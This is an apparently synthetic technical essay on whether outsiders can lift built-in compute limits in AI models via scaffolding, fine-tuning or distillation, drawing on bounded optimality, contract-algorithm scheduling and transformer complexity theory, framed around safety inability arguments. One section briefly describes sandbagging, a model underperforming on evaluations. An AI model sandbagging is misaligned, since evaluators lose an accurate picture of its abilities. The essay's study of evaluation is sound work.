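# Removing built-in compute limits from AI models through fine-tuning, scaffolding or distillation

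## What a built-in compute limit is and how outsiders can lift it

A built-in compute limit is a bound, set by an AI model's architecture or training, on how much computation the model does for each answer. Such a limit can support an inability argument, which is a safety argument that a system cannot cause a given harm even if it tries or someone misuses it. How much support it gives depends on whether people who did not build the model can undo the limit by wrapping the model in other software, training it further, or training another model on its outputs.

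The clearest example of a built-in compute limit is BT4, a neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero that can pick a move without looking ahead. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters or weights, come from training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4 as doing this arithmetic in 15 successive layers. The position passes through the layers once, and the network outputs a probability for each move. BT4 reaches grandmaster level by playing the most probable move, which requires the same amount of computation whether the position calls for a simple recapture or a ten-move combination. A network that goes from position to choice in one pass is called a policy network.

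Suppose that someone who had no part in the training runs such a network several thousand times for every move. Feeding it the same position each time would achieve nothing, since the same numbers in give the same numbers out. The runs have to go to different positions, and the usual way of choosing them is tree search: exploring possible sequences of moves, with the network proposing and scoring them. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, sets out the version that DeepMind's AlphaZero program used. It needs a network with a second output, an estimate of who is winning, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Ordinary software plays moves and replies on a copy of the board until it reaches a position it has not tried. It runs the network there and carries the estimate back along the line of moves to the position on the real board. To decide which move to follow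 next, it computes for each candidate

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

and takes the largest. Q is the value found for the move so far, P the probability that the network gave it at first sight, N the number of visits to the position, and n the number of visits to the move.

Braun's example is a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. To use invented numbers, the network might give that move a probability of 0.6 and a quieter move 0.1. After 100 visits, the pawn-winning move has had 89 and the quiet move 9, so the second term of the sum is 0.10 for the pawn-winning move and 0.15 for the quiet one. If the search has found the dangerous reply by then, Q for the pawn-winning move might have dropped to −0.2, while Q for the quiet move is 0.1. The sums are now −0.10 and 0.25, so the next visit goes to the quiet move. If this continues, the quiet move ends up with the most visits and the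 program plays it, even though the network's parameters haven't changed.

The one-pass network is not badly designed, because a designer who knows that a program will get one pass per move has every reason to pack all its skill into that pass. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, formalized this idea in 1995 as bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal program is the one that does best at a given task on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian objected that older standards of rationality ignored the time that thinking takes, so a chess program could count as rational and still need 10^50 times too long to find the right move. They compare whole programs instead. Among all the programs that fit into a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules, and that program is bounded-optimal for that computer.

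The best procedure can depend on how fast the machine is. In one example from their paper, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a six-second limit, the five-second procedure is best. On a machine twice as fast, the seven-second procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds and beats it. The same caution applies to budget-specific models, which are designed or trained to do their best within one fixed amount of computation. We can't tell from a model's rank at that budget how well it would do with ten times as much computation or as part of a larger program.

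### Four kinds of limit

The same questions arise for language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. A language model reads and writes tokens (words or pieces of words). It produces one token with each pass through the network, then adds that token to the input for the next pass. Training compute is the computation used to adjust the model's parameters before anyone uses it. Compute at use, or inference compute, is the computation used to produce each answer afterwards. All four limits below concern inference compute.

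One limit comes from the architecture. A language model puts every token through the same number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform in a single pass. Chess networks of this type have the same limit. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained one with 16 layers, and that number stays the same whatever the input.

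A trained habit of short reasoning is a less rigid limit than a fixed number of layers. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer, because each token brings another pass through the model and leaves a partial result in the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) shows two responses to a riddle that asks what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" at once and then defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the coffee bean. The fixed number of layers does not force the hasty answer, since how long a model reasons before answering depends largely on its training.

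A model's memory is also limited by its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anything outside the window has no effect on that call. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues takes 79 tokens, enough for one position and one candidate move but not for the history of the game. Chess games can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. The network cannot detect this without a record of earlier positions, so they had to add a workaround.

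The software or hardware running a model can also enforce runtime caps, such as a maximum answer length, a time limit, or a token budget (the number of tokens the model may read and write on one task). Braun's search budget, a set number of visits per move, is a runtime cap, and a faster computer just finishes it sooner. Strictly speaking, a runtime cap is not built in, but it is easy to mistake for a built-in limit because a model that has learned to stop early can look much like one that a server has cut off. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) separates the two when it compares families of reasoning models, listing the training method separately from the controls that apply at use. The provider of a hosted model or the user of a downloaded one can change a runtime cap in a moment, because they run the software.

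### Three outside routes and the access each needs

A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model many times and combines the results, as tree search does in chess. With a language model, a scaffold might split a task into pieces, handle each piece in a separate call, and carry notes from one call to the next, which also gets around a small context window. Models can write scaffolds too. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies strong models that build scaffolds for weaker ones without changing the weaker models' parameters.

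A scaffold can add computation without anyone intending it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines a scaffold that has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stop and report a difficulty before continuing. Writing the report may prompt the agent to reason more where it is uncertain, so the computation used on a task can increase even though the model and its reasoning-effort setting stay the same.

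Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a model's state from methods that only use more computation when the model is run. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the state. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, so training on long worked solutions can teach it to write long ones. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a programmable grader scores each candidate response and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. Both forms can change a model's tendency to reason briefly and how well it uses its existing layers, but neither adds layers.

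Lifting a limit is seldom too expensive for outsiders. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving finished models and estimated that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. They concluded that a much wider range of people can improve a leading model than can build one.

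Distillation, in the broad sense, leaves the original model (the teacher) unchanged and trains another model (the student) on its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the term's original, narrower sense, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that a particular teacher assigns to every possible next token. The narrower kind therefore requires access to those probabilities, not just the teacher's text. Licences and terms of service commonly set rules on distillation, but these are legal rather than technical barriers.

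Distillation can get round a compute limit in two ways. An outsider can pick a student model that does not share the limit, for instance one with a longer context window. Or the teacher can be a model combined with search, whose slow answers the student learns to give quickly. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to score about 15 billion pairs of position and move, then trained a network to predict the scores. This second method becomes expert iteration when it is repeated in a loop. A model with search produces better answers than the model alone, the model trains on them, and the improved model is used in the next round of search. Braun trained a chess network this way from random starting parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly surpass the best existing models, because it needs a teacher that already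 exists. Expert iteration partly avoids this problem, because the model learns from answers it produced itself with the help of search.

How much an outsider can do with these methods depends on their access to the model. Auditors usually distinguish three levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access as that plus a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) instead classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access. For compute limits, four levels are more useful: a fixed set of outputs, repeated calls, a fine-tuning service, and the weights themselves.

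| Route | What changes | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The software around the model | Repeated calls |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | A fine-tuning service |
| Distillation | A different model, the student | A stock of the teacher's outputs, and a student that one can train |

Providers can withdraw access to fine-tuning. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. According to an email quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Other firms still sell fine-tuning services. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where customers bring their own data, code and rewards.

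The developer has no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Whoever holds the weights has every level of access, sets the runtime caps, and can even change the architecture and train the altered model. The developer also cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

### One call and many calls

A claim about a compute limit has to specify whether the limit applies to a model or a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews how regulators and researchers use the two terms. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is a model plus other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A limit on what a model does in one call may hold without limiting what a system can do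 by making ten thousand calls and keeping notes between them. The ten thousand calls may achieve nothing that one call could not, but that needs a separate argument.

Counting passes takes some care. Ruoss and colleagues describe their chess players as working without explicit search, but the strongest one runs its network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the best score. Only the variant trained to copy Stockfish's choice directly runs once per position. A single call to a language model involves one pass for each token it writes, so a thousand-token answer takes a loop of a thousand passes, even without a scaffold.

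In games, a bare network and a system built around it are compared by Elo rating, which is estimated from match results. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half a win. That is 50% at equal ratings, about 76% with a 200-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead. Ratings from different pools of opponents are not directly comparable, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against directly comparing the ratings from their tournament among programs with those from the website Lichess.

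### Missing abilities and unused ones

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. It may answer too briefly, refuse, or follow an instruction that the tester never saw. It may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its capabilities on an evaluation. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, and how far this can go depends on the tester's access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that reading a model's chain of thought can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a true limit on its ability, and that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

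Outsiders can also get around a compute limit by running the model repeatedly on the same problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts will usually fail a single try, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. An evaluator who looked only at pass@1 might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

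When only one of a hundred attempts is correct, an outsider needs a verifier to find it. A verifier is a test, program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. For mathematics, it can check for an exact match with a known result, and for computer code, it can run automatic tests. Without a good verifier, a high pass@k may be of little practical use to an outsider.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it. If brief training on a few examples produces long, competent reasoning, the most likely explanation is that the model already had most of the ability. But training can also teach new abilities, so this inference gets weaker the more data the training takes.

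## Theory: combining programs built for fixed deadlines

A model built for one compute budget might still be useful as part of a larger program with a bigger budget. Research on real-time programs in the 1990s answered a version of this question. Someone who has a good program for each deadline can combine these programs into one that works for any deadline, if it runs on a machine about four times as fast. The result is much less useful to someone who has only one program with one fixed budget.

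### Bounded optimality and faster machines

Russell and Subramanian write V(l, M, E) for the expected score of a program l that runs on a machine M in a set of environments E. For chess, E might be tournament games against a pool of grandmasters. The program l is bounded-optimal if

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run.

The comparison covers only programs that M can run, whereas a perfectly rational agent must do at least as well as every conceivable way of responding to what it observes. Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviour, which some program produces eventually, from feasible behaviour, which some program produces on time.

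Bounded optimality is a strict property, because a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they compare sorting methods, and they usually ignore constant factors and look at how the running time grows with the length of the list. Asymptotic bounded optimality makes a similar allowance for programs with deadlines. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, let Vmin(l, M, n) be the lowest score that l gets in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the machine M made k times faster. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on M if there are constants k and N such that

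Vmin(l, kM, n) ≥ Vmin(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above N.

In other words, l would match any rival on all sufficiently complex problems if it ran on a machine k times faster. Another version of the definition uses the expected score instead of the lowest and drops n.

Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program k times as much time because a later deadline might not make the program compute any longer. They explain in a footnote that the programs they have in mind control their own running time and trade it off against the quality of the answer.

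The definition gives only l the faster machine, while its rivals stay on M. A program that is bounded-optimal on M therefore passes the expected-score version with k = 1, even if a built-in compute limit keeps it from using extra speed. The one-pass chess network BT4, for example, would choose the same move on a machine ten times as fast, only sooner, while a program that searches could use the extra speed to look further ahead. So a proof that a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal on M doesn't show how it would compare with the best programs for 10M.

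### Contract algorithms and the doubling schedule

A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. If it is set up to run for ten seconds and someone stops it after nine, it may produce nothing usable. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, give the example of approximation methods that fill in a large table of partial results. More time allows a better approximation, but a half-filled table may be worthless.

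The user can stop an interruptible algorithm at any moment and take the best answer so far. Hill climbing, which keeps making small improvements to a candidate solution, works this way. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) points out that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, but may be unable to use the extra time if the deadline is extended.

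Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, found a general way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. Run it with a budget of 1 second, then start it again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. When the interruption comes, return the answer from the longest run that has finished. At any time T from 1 second onwards, that run is longer than T/4. The proof takes three steps:

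1. The runs of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^k take 2^(k+1) − 1 seconds altogether.
2. Suppose that the longest finished run at time T has length 2^k. The next run, of length 2^(k+1), is still going. It will end at 2^(k+2) − 1 seconds, so T is smaller than that.
3. Since 2^(k+2) is four times 2^k, T is less than four times the length of the longest finished run.

If the interruption comes at T = 100 seconds, the runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds have finished, the last of them at 63 seconds, and the 64-second run would not finish until 127. The longest finished run is therefore 32 seconds, a little under a third of the time spent. The ratio of time spent to longest finished run rises to almost 4 just before 127 seconds, then drops to just under 2 when the 64-second run finishes.

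| Run under way | Ends at | Longest finished run just before that | Ratio of time spent to that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.88 |
| 32 | 63 | 16 | 3.94 |
| 64 | 127 | 32 | 3.97 |

The ceiling on this ratio, here 4, is the schedule's acceleration ratio. On a machine four times as fast, the schedule would have finished a run with at least as much computation as a single run on the original machine planned for the actual deadline, no matter when that deadline came. This guarantees only the length of the run, and extending the guarantee to the quality of the answer requires assuming, as Bernstein and colleagues do, that a longer run never gives a worse answer.

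Doubling is the best growth rate because it gives the lowest acceleration ratio. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the ratio is *a*²/(*a* − 1) (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020, *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*). This is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for tripling. Growth by a factor of 1.5 also gives 4.5, because too much time goes into short runs that later ones replace.

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no other pattern of run lengths gets below 4 on a single processor. Bernstein and colleagues' proof for any number of processors becomes quite short when there is only one. Each run can be assumed to be longer than the last, since a shorter one would add nothing. Let S(i) be the total length of the first i runs and r the acceleration ratio. Just before run i + 1 ends, the time is almost S(i+1),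 and the longest finished run has length S(i) − S(i−1). Hence

S(i+1) ≤ r × (S(i) − S(i−1)).

Let P(i) = S(i+1)/S(i), the factor by which the total grows. Dividing both sides by S(i) gives P(i) ≤ r × (1 − 1/P(i−1)). Either the growth factor at some step is at least as large as the one before, or it falls at every step and approaches a limit. In both cases there is a number c above 1 with c ≤ r × (1 − 1/c), so r ≥ c²/(c − 1). That fraction is at least 4, because c² − 4c + 4 = (c − 2)² cannot be negative.

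The factor of 4 applies when the interruption comes at the worst possible moment. If interruptions come at random times, the average-case formula of López-Ortiz and colleagues gives a ratio of about 3 for the doubling schedule. Extra processors also lower the ratio, since they can work on runs of different lengths at the same time. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the best possible ratio with m processors is (m+1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

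A forecast of the interruption time can also lower the ratio. Angelopoulos and Kamali showed that a schedule can achieve a ratio of 2 if the forecast is correct and no more than 4 if it is wrong. They scale the doubling schedule so that one run ends exactly at the predicted moment. With a forecast of 100 seconds, the last runs would take about 12.5, 25 and 50 seconds, with the 50-second run ending at 100 seconds. But if the interruption came at 99.9 seconds, only the 25-second run would have finished, and the ratio would be back near 4. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that every schedule with both guarantees has this weakness. It also shows that if the forecast is a probability distribution over interruption times, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, while the worst case stays at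 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) gives ways to choose among the schedules with the best worst-case ratio, based on how they perform when the forecast is somewhat wrong. All of these schedules depend on an algorithm that can use budgets of different sizes.

### A program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian apply the doubling idea to whole programs. In their simplest setting, a program is a sequence of rules, each with a fixed running time and a known average quality. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best rule it has completed. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single best rule that can finish in time, since anything run before it would be wasted.

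An uncertain deadline changes this, because a short rule can provide a fallback answer while a longer one runs. Russell and Subramanian model a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives, using any of 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine.

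The best sequence depends on how the deadlines are distributed, but a universal program does well under any distribution. More exactly, it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a family of scoring rules that rank the possible actions in the same order and differ only in how the score depends on time. A universal program can be built by running a good program for a deadline of 1 time unit, then one for 2 units, then one for 4, and so on, with a termination test after each.

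Russell and Subramanian work this out for the three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. No procedure finishes within 1 second, so the best program for that deadline does nothing. The 2-second procedure is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second procedure is best for 8 seconds. The universal program therefore does nothing at first, runs the 2-second procedure twice, and then runs the 7-second one. It never uses the 5-second procedure, because none of the doubled deadlines falls between 5 and 7 seconds.

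Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. A bounded-optimal program for this case runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. It has an answer worth 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds and one worth 0.5 after that, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the same machine, the universal program would not complete the 7-second procedure until 11 seconds, after the last possible deadline, and its expected value is only 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, it has the answer worth 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and the one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Its answer is then always at least as good as that of the bounded-optimal program on the slower machine, and its expected value is about 0.55.

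The factor of four applies when each component is the best program for its own deadline. If the components are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, each has its own constant k, and the factor becomes four times the largest k. With infinitely many components, this requires the constants to have an upper bound.

The termination test is simple when a signal announces the deadline, because the program can stop at the signal and act on its best result so far. It is harder when there is no deadline and each second of delay reduces the value of acting. The right time to stop then depends on how fast the value falls, which the program can't learn from its runs. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the universal program a target, which they call an aspiration level. The target, which someone still has to supply, is the quality that a program designed for that rate of loss would reach. The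 universal program stops as soon as one of its components reaches the target, and the extra speed ensures that this happens no later than the specialized program would have acted.

### When there is only one program

A single piece of software can supply the programs for different deadlines. A chess program that searches to a chosen depth provides a different program at each depth, and many game programs search one move deep, then two, then three, until time runs out. A language model with a reasoning-effort setting is similar, within the range of its settings. A network that puts each position through the same layers once provides only one program.

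Every such family has a best member, and doubling the deadline can't improve on it. In the three-procedure example, the 7-second procedure is still the best program for a deadline of 16 seconds, 32 seconds or an hour. The universal program would run it repeatedly, and the answer would still be worth 0.7. This doesn't prove that outsiders can't remove the limit, because the theorem covers only one way of combining programs, in which each component works on the original problem and the machine picks one of their answers.

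Rerunning a single deterministic program, such as the one-pass chess network, on the same input produces the same answer every time. Any improvement has to come from the surrounding software's own work or from a different input.

Randomness, such as a language model's token sampling, makes the runs differ, but someone then has to choose among the results. In Russell and Subramanian's setting, this choice is trivial because each rule's quality is known beforehand. But ten samples from one model all have the same expected quality before anyone looks at them, so choosing well requires evidence from the answers themselves, such as a verifier's judgement or agreement among the samples.

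An outer loop can also divide the task, so that each part gets a full budget of its own. Russell and Subramanian expected their construction to extend to systems in which one program's output becomes another's input. They saw sharing the time among the parts as the main difficulty. For tree-shaped systems in which each part draws on a limited number of others, they cite a method that solves this problem in time proportional to the size of the system. But the method requires a task that has already been divided, and some tasks may have no useful division. Lookahead in games avoids the need for such a division because the rules generate the new inputs.

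An outsider who can train models could instead create the missing members of the family. Russell and Subramanian's learning scheme works this way, training a separate rule for each running time up to the longest the machine can accommodate. They also speculated, without proof, that good designs would stay good over a fairly wide range of machine speeds, unless the machine was so small that minor changes altered the best design or so powerful that it could compute the ideal decision outright. If they are right, a model tuned to one compute budget would often be a reasonable starting point for a somewhat larger budget.

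Even a deterministic program can benefit from repeated runs if each run can read what earlier runs wrote. The input then changes every time, so the argument about identical copies no longer applies. Bernstein and colleagues mention algorithms that save information from one run to speed up the next, but leave them out of their analysis. How much a network with a fixed number of layers can gain from reading its earlier output depends on what it can compute in one pass and how much it can write between passes.

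## Theory: networks of fixed depth and memory run in a loop

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers and a bounded context window. It can still do long computations if it writes down intermediate results and reads them again on later passes. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and hardware a problem requires, gives fairly precise results on how much this loop adds to what a transformer can compute. With suitable weights and enough storage, a loop around a small transformer can carry out any algorithm. Most of the proofs don't show whether an already trained model has such weights, so this has to be tested on real models.

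### Serial steps in one pass

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. An attention step lets every token take in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. All the tokens can go through a layer at the same time, but a layer can't start until the one below it has finished. Information moves only up through the layers and across to later tokens, so to use a result from the top layer in the bottom layer, the model has to write it out as a token and begin another pass.

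Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated it for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, counting operations that each take at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a computer can add both pairs at the same time, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Their toy example has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 operations (a multiplication and an activation function), the second takes 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function) and the output takes 3, so the serial depth is 9.

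The smallest Gemma 3 model has a serial depth of at most 4,490 at its maximum text length, and the largest has at most 11,662. Doubling the text length adds only 8 to the smallest model's bound, so a longer prompt adds much more parallel work but hardly any serial steps.

Theorists study an idealized case in which the number of layers stays constant while the input length n grows without limit. They compare such networks with circuits of simple logic gates. The class AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. These circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The class TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With these gates a circuit can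 count, and it can add up a long list of numbers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in AC0 if it answers without a chain of thought and stores each number with a constant number of bits. If the number of bits may grow in proportion to log n, the limit is TC0. They proved the TC0 limit for fixed-point numbers and left open the case of floating-point numbers, which real models use.

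### Composing permutations one step at a time

A standard example of a problem that seems to need many serial steps is finding the final order of five objects, such as cups in a row, after a long list of rearrangements. The instruction 23451 means that the first place gets the cup from the second place, the second gets the cup from the third, and so on, until the last gets the cup from the first.

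| Step | Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 12345 |
| 1 | 21345 | 21345 |
| 2 | 23451 | 13452 |
| 3 | 12354 | 13425 |

A model that writes down each arrangement can work out the next one from only the latest arrangement and the next instruction. A shallow network can do this in one pass, so a list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 written steps.

A network that writes nothing down could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions and one more each time the list doubles, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. Most complexity theorists doubt that a cleverer method would avoid this, though one might exist. The mathematician David Barrington proved in 1986 that if TC0 contained this problem, it would also contain every problem in NC1, the class of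 problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log n. The claim that transformers can't solve the permutation problem in one pass therefore depends on the unproved assumption that NC1 is larger than TC0, at least when the number of bits can grow.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. Li and colleagues' main theorem is that a transformer of constant depth with about T written steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, for any T that grows no faster than a power of n. In the proof, the network writes the output of one gate per step. Its position encodings, which normally tell a transformer where each token is in the text, describe the circuit by giving the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention retrieves the two values, and the feed-forward network applies the gate. Since every value goes back into the text, each pass only has to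 compute one gate, however deep the circuit is.

A very short chain doesn't help in this idealized setting. If the number of written steps grows only in proportion to log n, the possible chains are few enough for a circuit to try them all in parallel, so the model stays within AC0 or TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes that no training method lets a handful of written tokens replace the long chain that a serial task needs, and that a student distilled to answer at once has the same limit as any other model without a chain. For such tasks, an outsider who wants to lift the limit has to let the model write more or change its architecture.

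Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on the permutation task. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Giving the networks the intermediate arrangements as extra training labels, but no extra passes, didn't solve the problem. With a chain, even shallow networks learned the task. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow networks trained with the extra labels did well without a chain up to moderate lengths.

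Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* that later passes use the written values. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on long multiplication. When they changed a carry in the model's working from 2 to 4, its result for 8493 × 7 changed from 59451 to 59471, which is the result the wrong carry should produce. They also found a limit to how much computation fits between two written values. In a puzzle about paths through a grid of numbers, they merged neighbouring results so that one step could require up to three of the original operations, and accuracy on larger numbers fell almost to zero.

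### One trained model with external memory

Li and colleagues' theorem is about weights that someone could choose. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) instead sets out to simulate a universal Turing machine with an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. A universal one can simulate every other and so run any algorithm. The one Schuurmans used has 15 states and two symbols.

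The language model can't do this without external memory, because a deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text has only finitely many possible inputs. Schuurmans stored the tape in a dictionary outside the model, with a loop of ordinary code around both:

1. The code fetches the prompt for the machine's current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next state.
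3. The code copies the reply into memory and starts again.

In state A with a 0 under the head, for example, the correct reply is to write 0, move right and go to state B. If the head is at cell 42, the code stores 0 there, changes the position to 43 and loads the prompt for state B.

The loop can only produce 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 and got the right reply each time. Since the model's output was deterministic, this shows that every step of every computation will be correct.

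This is stronger evidence about a real model than a proof that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show much about how useful the model is. The model only has to apply a table of 29 rules, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. Each tiny step also requires a call to a model with 540 billion parameters. The prompts were hard to get right. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable replies to "if, then, else" instructions.

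In a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) objected that the code in the earlier system had done part of the computing. They removed the dictionary and the code that interpreted the replies, leaving one long string of symbols. The model reads a short window at the front of the string, its output goes to the end, and the window moves along by one symbol. They found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system of this kind. Ordinary chatbot software works differently, adding each new token directly after the text that the model has just read.

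### Recursive calls

A model can also get around a small context window by calling itself. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), the model can write a call at any point. The surrounding software then pauses the current text and starts a new one that contains only the subproblem. When the new text ends with an answer, the software adds the answer to the paused text and discards the rest of the new text. The software can store many paused texts while the model reads only one.

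The local context S(n) is the length of the longest text the model has to read at once for an input of length n. The 2026 theorem is that recursive models with local context proportional to S(n) can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in exp(O(S(n))) steps, which is exponential in S(n). In this version, S(n) must be at least n because the text includes the input.

The saving is possible because a question about a long computation can be short. The symbol in cell p after step t depends only on the cell's symbol, the head's position and the machine's state after step t − 1. The model can get each of these facts with another call, which leads to calls about step t − 2, and so on back to the start. Besides the input, each text needs little more than the numbers t and p, and 100 binary digits are enough to write any number below 2^100.

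The paused questions may form a stack as deep as the number of steps, but the time needed can grow much faster. If every question led to two questions about the previous step and the software didn't store earlier answers, a computation of 100 steps would need about 2^100 questions. Storing the answers avoids the repetition, but a computation that itself takes 2^100 steps would still take too long to run.

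The same paper compares this with other ways to run a model whose context has length S:

| How the model runs | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| Written steps in one text | Every problem that takes about S steps, and none that needs much more than S² |
| One text with periodic summaries | Every problem that needs about S cells of memory |
| Recursive calls, fixed number of levels | At least the same as with summaries |
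| Recursive calls, any number of levels | Every problem that takes up to exp(O(S)) steps |

Yang and colleagues also proved that a more elaborate scaffold with the same local context can't go beyond the last row unless its tools can do harder computations. In practice, they had to train models to use the calls. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on recursive solutions to logic puzzles, and it answered 98% of easy puzzles correctly. On puzzles harder than any in its training, it scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

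### From possible weights to trained ones

Training may not find the weights that a proof describes. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that an ordinary transformer with a chain of thought can imitate a recursive model with only a few more layers. But when they trained both on the same worked solutions, the ordinary model failed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive one stayed accurate. In one example, the value of an inner subproblem happened to equal the final answer throughout the training data. The ordinary model could learn to copy that value instead of solving the problem, but the recursive model couldn't because it didn't have access to it.

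Li and colleagues' construction also allows a different network for every input length and builds the circuit into the network's position encodings. So an outsider with one finished model can't assume that it contains the right circuit for a new task, or that a prompt can supply one.

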